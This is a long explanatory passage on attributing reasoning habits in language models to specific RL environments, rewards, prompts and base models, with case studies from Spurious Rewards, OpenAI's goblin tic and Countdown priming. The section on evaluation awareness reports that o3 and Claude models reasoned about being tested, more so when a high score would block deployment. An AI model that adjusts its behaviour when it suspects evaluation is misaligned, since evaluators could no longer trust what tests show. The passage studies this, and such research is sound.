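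They also tracked a strategy they call code reasoning. The model writes a Python program in its response and predicts the program's output, because it has no tool to run the code. Before training, 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500 contained the word "python". Under random rewards, that share rose as high as 95.6%.

Their counts for step 150 allow a comparison of all the rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy | Responses with code |
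|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 47.4% |
| The model's own majority answer | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Chosen wrong answers | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Any answer in a box | 71.4% | 93.2% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82.0% |

By step 150, code use had fallen by 17.6 points under correct rewards and risen by 17 under random ones. The difference means that the information in the reward had lowered code use by almost 35 points. Early in training, the same subtraction would have given a positive result, because code use rose sharply under correct rewards and only gradually under random ones.

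The random run's environment rewarded nothing in particular, and the model already used code in most of its responses before training. Someone who saw only that run might still wrongly conclude that the environment had instilled code reasoning.

Using more code helped this model. Before training, 60.9% of its responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. When Shao and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain from training came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

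With correct rewards, by contrast, the model switched from code to words on 160 of the 500 questions, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 58% to 78%. On the 103 questions that it answered in words both before and after training, accuracy rose from 28% to 88%. Correct rewards made the model much better at reasoning in words, and random rewards improved this less.

The effect of random rewards didn't carry over to other model families. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models, and the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or fell. Correct rewards also clearly outperformed the others for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed the model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

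The gain on MATH-500 is less impressive next to a good prompt. Random rewards took the model to about 71%, and Liu and colleagues had measured 69% for the same base model with no template at all. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that adding one worked example to the prompt, without any training, raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%. Even irrelevant text can help. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the question improved on Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few examples before anyone credits it with better reasoning. By that test, random rewards taught this model little or nothing, and even the 78.5% that it reached with correct rewards is only about three points above the best prompt. (The evaluations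 differ in their details, so the comparison is approximate.)

### Why random rewards helped

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in June 2025, but their revised abstract of February 2026 attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping of large updates. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 before clipping stops it. The upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping can cut short a decrease in a likely token's probability but never an increase. Random rewards cause increases and decreases equally often, so likely tokens gradually become more likely.

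To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. In the main comparison, code use and accuracy rose reliably only with clipping on. Runs without it varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got different results with the same model and similar settings. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence than this calculation. Under random rewards, the large part points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out, whereas a small correction that always points the same way adds up over hundreds of steps.

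The two groups agree that clipping under random rewards concentrates a model on its usual outputs. Chen and colleagues found that outputs became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. This effect matters most for attributing a strategy because such a model will use a common strategy more often, whether or not its accuracy improves. By the same reasoning, a strategy that starts at 4% should tend to become rarer with clipping. If the algebra team did see checking rise from 4% to 35% under random rewards, it should look for another cause, such as longer responses or chance.

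*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains from random rewards to leaked test questions. On this view, the rewards make the model better at recalling answers it has already seen. Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarise the paper's evidence in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the questions, and Llama 3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

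Leakage could also partly explain why the model used code. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered familiar questions correctly when they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they retold the questions as a different story. They suspect that its pretraining data contained many solutions written with code. A team that measures a strategy on a public benchmark should therefore also measure it on newly written questions.

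*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the leakage inside the model and reports finding layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to solve would also meet this condition, so the label cannot separate recall from learning.

Chen and colleagues think that leakage cannot be the whole explanation, and that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. The rewards improved a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces, but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same leaked questions as the 7B model. The 7B model's gain disappeared when they trained it on harder problems from past AIME competitions. These results show that leakage is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues say that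 the improved Llama model's base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues did see gains in the 1.5B model, although they came later.

Their mathematical argument does not explain the gains either. They calculate how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when the rewards are random. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, the rewards of those 12, each minus the group average, should sum to 3. The expected loss under random rewards is also 3, so correct answers get no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The argument can still explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models.

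Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Their best evidence against leakage comes from the Operation tasks in KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles designed not to depend on prior knowledge. Neither of their two models could reconstruct any of these questions exactly, but random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised the two models' accuracy to 82.4% and 76.0%, respectively.

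Other results from Wu and colleagues fit less well with the idea that random or wrong rewards help when a model is already good at a task. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which they had classed the model as weak. Training with wrong labels lowered its accuracy from 17.2% to 12.8% on counterfactual puzzles, where they had classed it as strong. The idea also doesn't explain how random rewards improve accuracy, only when they do.

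Gupta and Joshi conclude that the question is still open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. Chen and colleagues cite an objection by Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to the algorithm's heuristics and to flaws in evaluation. The causes could also combine, for example if clipping concentrates a model on code it learned from leaked solutions.

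The algebra team can use a random-reward control without settling this dispute, because it would subtract any increase in checking that its own model shows under random rewards, whatever the cause. It cannot use a control run on someone else's model. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 model-training studies they reviewed use Qwen, and they recommend random-reward and format-reward baselines on more than one model family. Shao and colleagues make a similar recommendation on the conference page for *Spurious Rewards*.

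### Rewarding format, or wrong answers

A format-only reward gives a score of 1 to any response in the required format. This control matters when the base model often fails to use that format, because a model that learns to finish its answers may also check more of them. If checking increases as much with the format-only reward as with the full reward, then rewarding correct answers did not contribute to the increase.

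In *Spurious Rewards*, the format reward required only a non-empty box around the final answer, but it had produced the most code by step 150. To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues rewarded a response only if it had a box and did not contain "python". Accuracy then stopped improving. Rewarding correct answers under the same ban still raised accuracy, so that benefit didn't depend on code.

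Training on wrong labels tests whether the answer key has to be right. This control is weaker than it sounds because wrong labels can still contain useful information. Shao and colleagues took questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded responses that gave that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the right one, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels, which were built from a model's wrong answers, turned out to be correct.

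Inverting the reward, so that correct answers get 0 and incorrect ones get 1, is a sharper test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also uses it. If checking raises the algebra model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, it lowers the average inverted reward by 0.1, so training should discourage it. If checking becomes more common anyway, the increase cannot be due to its effect on accuracy.

### Changing only the prompt

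The prompt template can also determine which strategy the model learns. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of about 30,000 mathematics problems. Each copy had a different prompt, which instructed it to reason step by step, make a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that did not exist.

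The model trained with the planning prompt wrote numbered plans, the one trained with the knowledge prompt wrote definitions and formulas, and only the code prompt increased code-based reasoning. In four of the five runs, the prompted behavior was the one that increased most compared with the other runs. The exception was the prompt about non-existent examples, which led to the fewest mentions of examples and a style close to ordinary reasoning. The model trained with that prompt still had the best average accuracy, 47.6%, compared with 40.6% for the base model.

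The differences would have been hard to spot in the training curves, because reward and response length followed similar paths in all five runs. A team that compared only those curves could wrongly conclude that the prompt made no difference.

The study changed the reward slightly as well as the prompt. Half of the reward was for format, and the required tags changed with the prompt, so the planning model earned reward for putting text between planning tags. As a result, the model with the code prompt often solved a problem in words and then wrote, in the code section, that no Python was necessary. A case-insensitive search for "python" would have counted this as code reasoning. The format reward also led a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce the planning format without solving anything, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 49.4% to zero.

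Taveekitworachai and colleagues show that the prompt and its matching format reward can together determine a model's style. To attribute the style to the prompt alone, the algebra team should change the prompt's wording while keeping the same tags and reward, then test both trained models with both prompts. If the model checks its work often only when instructed to, the habit still depends on the instruction.

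### Changing the problems, or removing the payoff

After the earlier run on logic puzzles, only 10 of the 56 points could be attributed to algebra. But a new set of problems usually differs in difficulty, answer format and solution length as well as in subject. Difficulty alone can change the outcome, as it did when Chen and colleagues switched to AIME problems. The team should choose puzzles that the base model solves about as often as it solves the algebra problems, and whose answers the same kind of checker can read.

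The team could also keep the subject matter the same and train on fewer problems. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem with its correct answer, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 26.0 points, nearly as much as with the whole training set. Most of the gain therefore did not require a large, carefully chosen set of problems.

A more direct test is to make the strategy useless while changing as little else as possible. For example, the checker could score the first answer the model states and ignore any later correction. If the model writes "$x = 7$", substitutes it back, finds an error and changes its answer to $x = 5$, the checker scores the 7. The model still earns reward for a correct first answer but no longer earns it by correcting a wrong one.

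If checking still rises to 60%, correcting errors did not drive the rise. The link between checks and tidy answers might have caused it instead. If checking stays near 4%, the reward from corrections probably mattered. The team should still read some of the responses, though, because the model could learn to check its result before stating it, and those checks would still increase its reward.

This control is neutral towards checking, whereas the ban on "python" in *Spurious Rewards* punished the use of code. Punishing a strategy can show that a model can do without it, but we learn little about why the model had come to use it more. Shao and colleagues also ran the opposite test. When they rewarded every response that contained "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps. A run like this shows that training can spread a strategy quickly when it is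 rewarded, which makes it more informative if use of the strategy stays flat in a neutral environment.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, varied the payoff more finely. The researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on the product of the trigger's extra reward and how often the model used the trigger at the start. If ordinary strategies behave the same way, an environment's effect on checking depends on both the payoff for checking and how often the base model already checks.

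### Combining the controls

Suppose that the algebra team runs all of these controls and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration:

| Change to the environment | Checking afterwards | Gap from 60% | What the gap lets the team credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards shuffled within each group | 35% | 25 points | The link between reward and correct answers |
| Reward for format only | 30% | 30 points | Rewarding correctness as well as format |
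| Wrong answer key | 40% | 20 points | The accuracy of the answer key |
| Different prompt wording | 45% | 15 points | The original wording |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 10 points | The algebra problems |
| Later corrections ignored | 38% | 22 points | The payoff from correcting an answer |

The gaps add up to 122 points, more than twice the original rise of 56, because the controls overlap. For instance, shuffling the rewards also removes the reward for correcting an answer. Each gap therefore measures how much smaller the rise in checking would have been if the team had changed only that part, rather than that part's share of the rise.

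To find out whether two parts depend on each other, the team has to change both at once. With real rewards, algebra problems lead to 10 points more checking than logic puzzles. The team still needs to run logic puzzles with shuffled rewards. If that run ends at 25%, algebra adds 10 points whether or not the rewards are real, so the two effects are separate. If it ends at 35%, the same as algebra with shuffled rewards, the choice of problems matters only when correct answers earn the reward, and the team should credit the 10 points to the combination of algebra and real rewards.

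## Attribution when many environments are trained together

The algebra team could test its fourth premise because its run had only one environment. A company training a commercial model may mix dozens of environments in one run and also fine-tune the model on text from its earlier models. If the algebra problems are one of 20 environments, removing them leaves 19 others that may encourage checking, and the text from earlier models may also contain examples of it.

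The team also has to decide what to do with the training time freed by removing the algebra problems. Suppose that all 20 environments supply equal numbers of rollouts and favour checking equally, and that checking follows the earlier selection curve, from 0.1% to 50% in 69 steps. Checking still reaches 50% if the other environments fill the gap, but only 41% if the team shortens the run by 5% instead. The shortened run shows that the algebra problems contributed to the rise, but the full-length run shows that the other environments would have done just as well in their place, which contradicts the fourth premise.

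### When either environment is enough

Now suppose that the mix contains only algebra and physics problems. The table gives the rate of checking after training in two invented cases:

| Training environments | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4% | 4% |
| Algebra only | 60% | 4% |
| Physics only | 60% | 4% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Leave-one-out testing removes each environment in turn from the full mix. If either algebra or physics is enough to produce the full rise of 56 percentage points, removing one changes nothing because the other remains. The test then credits neither environment with any of the rise, which is the redundancy problem. If both are needed, the test credits each with all 56 points, or 112 in total.

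The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids both totals by averaging an environment's contribution over every order in which the team could add the environments. Writing $v$ for the rate of checking after training on a given set, the value for algebra is

$$\phi_{\text{algebra}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{algebra}) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{physics})]$$

If either environment is enough, algebra adds 56 points when it comes first and none when it comes second, for an average of 28. If both are needed, the two figures swap and the average is still 28. The shares now add up to the real rise, but a developer who wants to remove a habit needs the whole table to tell whether dropping algebra would work.

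The whole table has $2^n$ rows for $n$ environments, and every row except the base model is a separate training run. Ten environments need 1,024 rows and 20 need 1,048,576. R1-Zero's run cost about $200,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, so at that price per run the table for 20 environments would cost more than $200 billion. Removing each possible pair of the 20 environments takes only 190 runs, but would miss a strategy that any one of three environments could produce alone.

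Repeatedly halving the set of environments takes far fewer runs. The team splits the 20 environments into two groups of ten and trains on each group separately. If both groups produce checking, at least two environments or combinations can produce it. If only one does, the team splits that group again, and about ten runs are enough to find a single environment that produces checking on its own. A further run without that environment shows whether the rest can produce checking without it. If neither half produces checking, the strategy probably depends on a combination of environments that the split separated.

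*SCOPE* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test in which Qwen3-8B was trained on a mixture of long-form question answering, summarization, planning and writing tasks, and on four reduced mixtures that each left out one kind of task. All four reduced mixtures improved the model, but their average benchmark scores were at least 1.55 points lower than the full mixture's. The test did not measure reasoning strategies, and a strategy that all four kinds of task encourage could have been equally common in every run.

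### Tracing a habit without retraining

Because retraining is expensive, developers would like to work out what caused a habit from the records of a single run. Gradient-based methods compare the direction in which each rollout pushed the model's weights with the direction that would make the habit more likely. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several of these methods on a habit with a known cause. A short round of fine-tuning first introduced a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the link between the invented word "frobnitz" and the answer "QZXBT". The model then received a bonus for giving that answer during GRPO training.

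In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repeats. Removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference. The gradient methods were much less reliable. They identified the training steps that contained rewarded rollouts four to five times as well as chance, but so did ranking steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the habit. Their results for individual rollouts varied between repeats. A habit like checking, which a model can word in many ways, would probably be harder to trace than a single invented word.

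Nautiyal also found that models trained in separate runs with identical settings produced the invented word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. If the rate of checking varied as much, a 30-point gap between two mixtures could easily be due to chance, so each row of the table would need several runs.

### OpenAI's creature metaphors

OpenAI traced its GPT-5 models' frequent mentions of goblins to one reward in a production mix. The mentions are a verbal habit, not a reasoning strategy, since a model can call a bug a goblin without changing how it looks for the bug. But a word is much easier to count than a strategy, so attribution should be easier here.

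The investigation began with usage figures, which bear on the first and third premises. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. A word search is a good measure here, but it also counts legitimate uses, and OpenAI later found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The figures also compare two models in public use, whose users may have asked for different things. The second premise has no direct support, because OpenAI doesn't report how often the base model mentioned goblins.

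With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common again, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as in other responses. This suggested where to look for evidence on the fourth premise, but did not show that training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, which might bring out goblins even in a model never rewarded for mentioning them.

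OpenAI next used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the rewards of outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs from the same task that contained neither. Comparing outputs within a task removes the effect of reward differences between tasks. Suppose that stories earn an average reward of 0.8 and tax questions 0.4, and that goblins appear mostly in stories. A pooled comparison would then show higher rewards for outputs with goblins even if mentioning them had no effect on reward, whereas a comparison within each task would show no difference. Methods like GRPO also learn from reward differences between outputs from the same task.

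The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature-word outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is the best evidence for the fourth premise because it identifies a signal that would make the habit more common. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that fits the percentage is 21, with higher scores for the creature-word outputs in 16 of them. A reward unaffected by the words would favor them in at least 16 of 21 datasets by chance about 1% of the time.

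Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in general, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. The company could test this without any training by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same outputs and scoring them again.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain goblins in other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, which is better evidence for the third premise than public usage. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, as they would if one went from 1% to 3% and the other from 0.01% to 0.03%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to everything else. That is plausible, but another reward that applied in both conditions could also have raised both rates by a similar proportion.

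Fine-tuning may have spread the habit further, because a model can pick up habits from model outputs reused as fine-tuning examples, just as it can from those in pretraining data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. This affects the second premise, because a model fine-tuned on such data may already use the words fairly often when its reinforcement learning starts.

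Few people would dispute the fifth premise. Any large language model can already write "goblin", so the reward made the model use the word more often rather than teaching it the word.

### The missing run and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. This drop is evidence about the prompt, not the reward. If Nerdy users had started seeing goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds with no change to the model.

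In training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered out data containing creature words. It does not report retraining the model with only that reward removed. The fourth premise therefore depends on the paired comparison and the parallel rise, and nobody outside the company can tell how many mentions of goblins would have remained without the reward.

*D'BEAST* (2026), a study of autonomous driving agents, replays a fixed training log and removes either a whole update or only the penalty for a logged event. An experiment on the goblins would need the same distinction. The equivalent of removing only the penalty would be to keep the Nerdy tasks and their other rewards but drop the personality reward. OpenAI would have to repeat that part of the training rather than replay a fixed log, because a language model generates its own rollouts and would soon generate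 different ones under the new reward.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been in place, but OpenAI doesn't say. Its fine-tuning data already contained mentions of the creatures. If the reward and the data were each enough to produce the habit, removing only the reward from GPT-5.5 would have changed little, even if that reward had started the habit in an earlier model. The investigation may also have missed another cause.

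### A rise in evaluation awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own goals. They found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning trace that it might be taking a test, which is called *verbalised evaluation awareness*. This behavior resembles a reasoning strategy more than the goblins do, because it can change what the model decides to do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) investigated its origin in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 did this rose from 2% to 20.6% during a capabilities-focused part of its reinforcement learning. That part came before any safety training and included no alignment environments.

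The evidence that reasoning about oversight and grading increased during training is stronger than the evidence for the goblins, because it comes from checkpoints of one run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not name an environment that caused the increase, but they do give evidence against longer reasoning as the explanation. In a test where the model might falsify a log, reasoning about oversight and grading became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

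One test also varied the incentives. Awareness rose over training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it learned that a low score would. This shows which situations bring out the habit after training, but not which environments encouraged it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that reasoning about how a task is graded may be broadly useful for earning reward. If so, any environment with a hidden grader might encourage the habit, and removing one of them would not show whether it had contributed, because the others could still instill it.

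To identify the responsible environments, OpenAI could start with the paired comparison it used for the goblins. In each environment, it would check whether rollouts that mention grading or testing earn higher rewards than other rollouts on the same task, and shortlist the environments where they do. It would then continue training from a checkpoint before the rise in separate runs: one with the full mix, one without any of the shortlisted environments, and one for each shortlisted environment with only that environment added back. If awareness stayed near 2% without the shortlisted environments but rose when one was added back, that environment would be enough to cause a rise in that mix.

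### Later attempts to find the source

Anthropic has tried removing suspected causes as a group. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that evaluation awareness increased during training, and that some of the artificial scenarios used to test the model closely resembled scenarios from its training. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company removed categories of environments and data it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the rate rose during training to about Sonnet 4.5's level.

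Redundancy would produce this result, but other explanations fit too. The two models differ in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't report training Opus 4.5 with the suspected categories left in, so awareness might have ended even higher if they had been. Anthropic says it cannot fully determine the origin of the awareness, but suspects training that helped the model reason about the motives behind users' prompts. If that is right, a paired comparison could miss the cause, because environments where the model never mentions a test might still reward thinking about motives in general.

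The source may also differ between developers. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that, as he understood it, the habit came mostly from alignment fine-tuning in Sonnet 4.5 and from capabilities training in the OpenAI run. He thought these might be different forms of awareness.

Olmo 3's public checkpoints let outsiders track how a behavior changes from one training stage to the next. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter model throughout training on the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning traces mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference tuning, and then rose by about half on average during RLVR.

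The fine-tuning data explains part of this. On prompts that the two datasets share, 21% of the fine-tuning responses mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote those responses, so Olmo could have picked up the habit by imitating that model. In the preference data, 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk attribute the fall after preference tuning to these lower rates. But as a commenter on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* objected, preference tuning rewards the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, which should have made the habit more common. The frequency of a habit in the training data is therefore not enough to predict how training will change it.

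Bharadwaj and Kirk could attribute the rise during RLVR only to the stage as a whole, because the rollouts are not public. Without the rollouts, outsiders cannot make a paired comparison of rewards from the original run. They could still repeat the RLVR stage from the public checkpoint with groups of tasks removed, if they had enough compute.

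## Changing the starting model and keeping the environment

So far, the algebra team's controls have changed the environment and kept the same base model. The reverse experiment is to train several starting models in the same environment. If checking becomes more common in some models but not others, what those models had learned beforehand partly explains the increase.

### Two factors and four rates

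The invented twins from earlier, one pretrained with synthetic reasoning traces and one without, fill a two-by-two table of checking rates:

| Base model | Before the environment | After the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 0.5% | 10% |
| With traces | 4% | 60% |

The environment alone adds 9.5 percentage points and the traces alone add 3.5, but together they add 59.5. That is 46.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects, a difference statisticians call an *interaction*.

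The table doesn't determine how to divide those 46.5 points between the traces and the environment. If the team counts the traces first, the traces get 3.5 points and the environment gets 56. If it counts the environment first, the environment gets 9.5 and the traces get 50. The Shapley value would average the two orders and give the environment about 33, but that is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict the result of any actual run. For a team that will only train the model with traces, the relevant figure is 56, while a laboratory that wants to use the environment on a model without traces should expect 9.5.

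The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In log-odds, the environment adds 3.1 without traces and 3.6 with them, so the two factors hardly interact. The traces gave one twin a higher starting rate, so the same selection during training moved it up the steep part of the S-curve while the other twin was still on the flat part. A large interaction in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that the traces changed how the model learns.

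### Qwen and Llama on Countdown

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 by writing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, with four rollouts per puzzle, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

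To explain the gap, the team had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in each response:

- *verification*, or checking a result
- *backtracking*, or dropping an approach that has failed
- *subgoal setting*, or breaking the problem into steps
- *backward chaining*, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen used all four behaviors much more often than Llama did. It also used them more than Llama-3.1-70B, even though that model is more than 20 times its size. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy improved, while Llama rarely used any of the four at any point.

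Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of explicit checks would fall then, even if the model was still comparing each result with the target.

### Giving Llama the behaviours first

Qwen and Llama differ in far more than these four behaviours, so comparing them cannot by itself show that the behaviours caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the starting models before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviours, then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of the solutions. One set of solutions used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. After this *priming*, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

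Two controls tested whether longer responses alone would have helped. One used priming examples with an empty reasoning section, and the other filled that section with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real traces. In both, Llama reached only about 30–35%, much as it had without priming. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the four behaviours. The Qwen result is useful because the priming removed the habits from a model that had them, while the environment stayed the same.

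When the team primed Llama only with solutions that used all four behaviours but reached wrong answers, it did as well after reinforcement learning as when the priming solutions were correct. Llama therefore did not need correct examples to imitate. However, a model can still learn from a wrong Countdown solution how to combine the numbers and compare the result with the target, which it cannot learn from placeholder tokens. A fairer control would have been traces of the same length that work through the puzzle without any of the four behaviours.

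These experiments mainly measure how well the models learned the game, whereas the algebra team wants to know why a strategy became common. A model primed on backtracking already backtracks before it enters the environment, but training there still affected which strategies lasted. When the priming set contained all four strategies, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet each of the weakened strategies survived when the priming set paired it with backtracking alone. Whether a strategy survived therefore depended on the other strategies the model started with, as well as on the reward.

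### Changing the pretraining data

Priming used Countdown solutions, so it could have taught Llama the game as well as the four behaviours. For a broader test, Gandhi and colleagues used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Using Qwen-2.5-32B as a classifier, they found that backtracking and verification were infrequent in a random sample of 200,000 documents. They then built one training set from documents that contained the four behaviours and another from documents with almost none. They used the same model to rewrite each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens.

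Llama was pretrained further on one set or the other and then went through the same Countdown training. It performed about as well as Qwen with the behaviour-rich set, but improved little with the control set. This is close to the twin experiment, and it answers the worry about priming, since neither set was made of Countdown solutions. It also suggests that a small exposure can matter. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, about 1/12,000 the size of the Olmo 3 mid-training mix, although Llama was trained on them undiluted and immediately before reinforcement learning.

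The two sets still differed in more than the behaviours. They came from different documents, which may have covered different topics or levels of difficulty. The rewriting instructions also differed, since those for the behaviour-rich set alone required the behaviours to appear. Llama was in effect training on synthetic reasoning traces from Qwen. Rewriting the same documents twice, once with the behaviours and once without, would have removed the difference in source documents.

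### Ten base models

A comparison of two models can mislead if one of them is unusual. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families with GRPO, using about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems and a reward for correct answers only. They adopted Gandhi's framework, replacing backward chaining with *enumeration* (going through cases one by one), and had GPT-4o judge which responses to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, contained each behaviour. The pattern varied widely:

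| Base model | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold from low levels |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold, with smaller rises in verification and enumeration |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B | All four were common from the start and barely changed |
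| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | All four stayed rare |

A team that had trained only Mistral-Small-24B would have concluded that its environment instilled verification, while a team that had trained only Qwen-2.5-7B would have concluded that the same recipe did not.

These results and those of the Countdown experiments are both consistent with the selection curve, though they seem to conflict. In the Countdown experiments, the model that already had the behaviours gained most, whereas here the larger Qwen models already had them and their rates barely moved. Suppose training adds 3 to a strategy's log-odds whatever the model. A strategy that starts at 0.1% ends at 2%, one that starts at 5% ends at 51%, and one that starts at 95% ends at 99.7%. The rise is small at both ends and large in between, so prior exposure can increase or reduce the measured gain.

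The environment wasn't quite the same for every model. Zeng and colleagues gave simpler prompts to models that followed instructions poorly and matched problem difficulty to each model's ability. Mistral-7B-v0.1 got worse as the problems became harder, while Qwen-2.5-7B got better. Some of the variation in the table may therefore come from differences in the prompts and problems.

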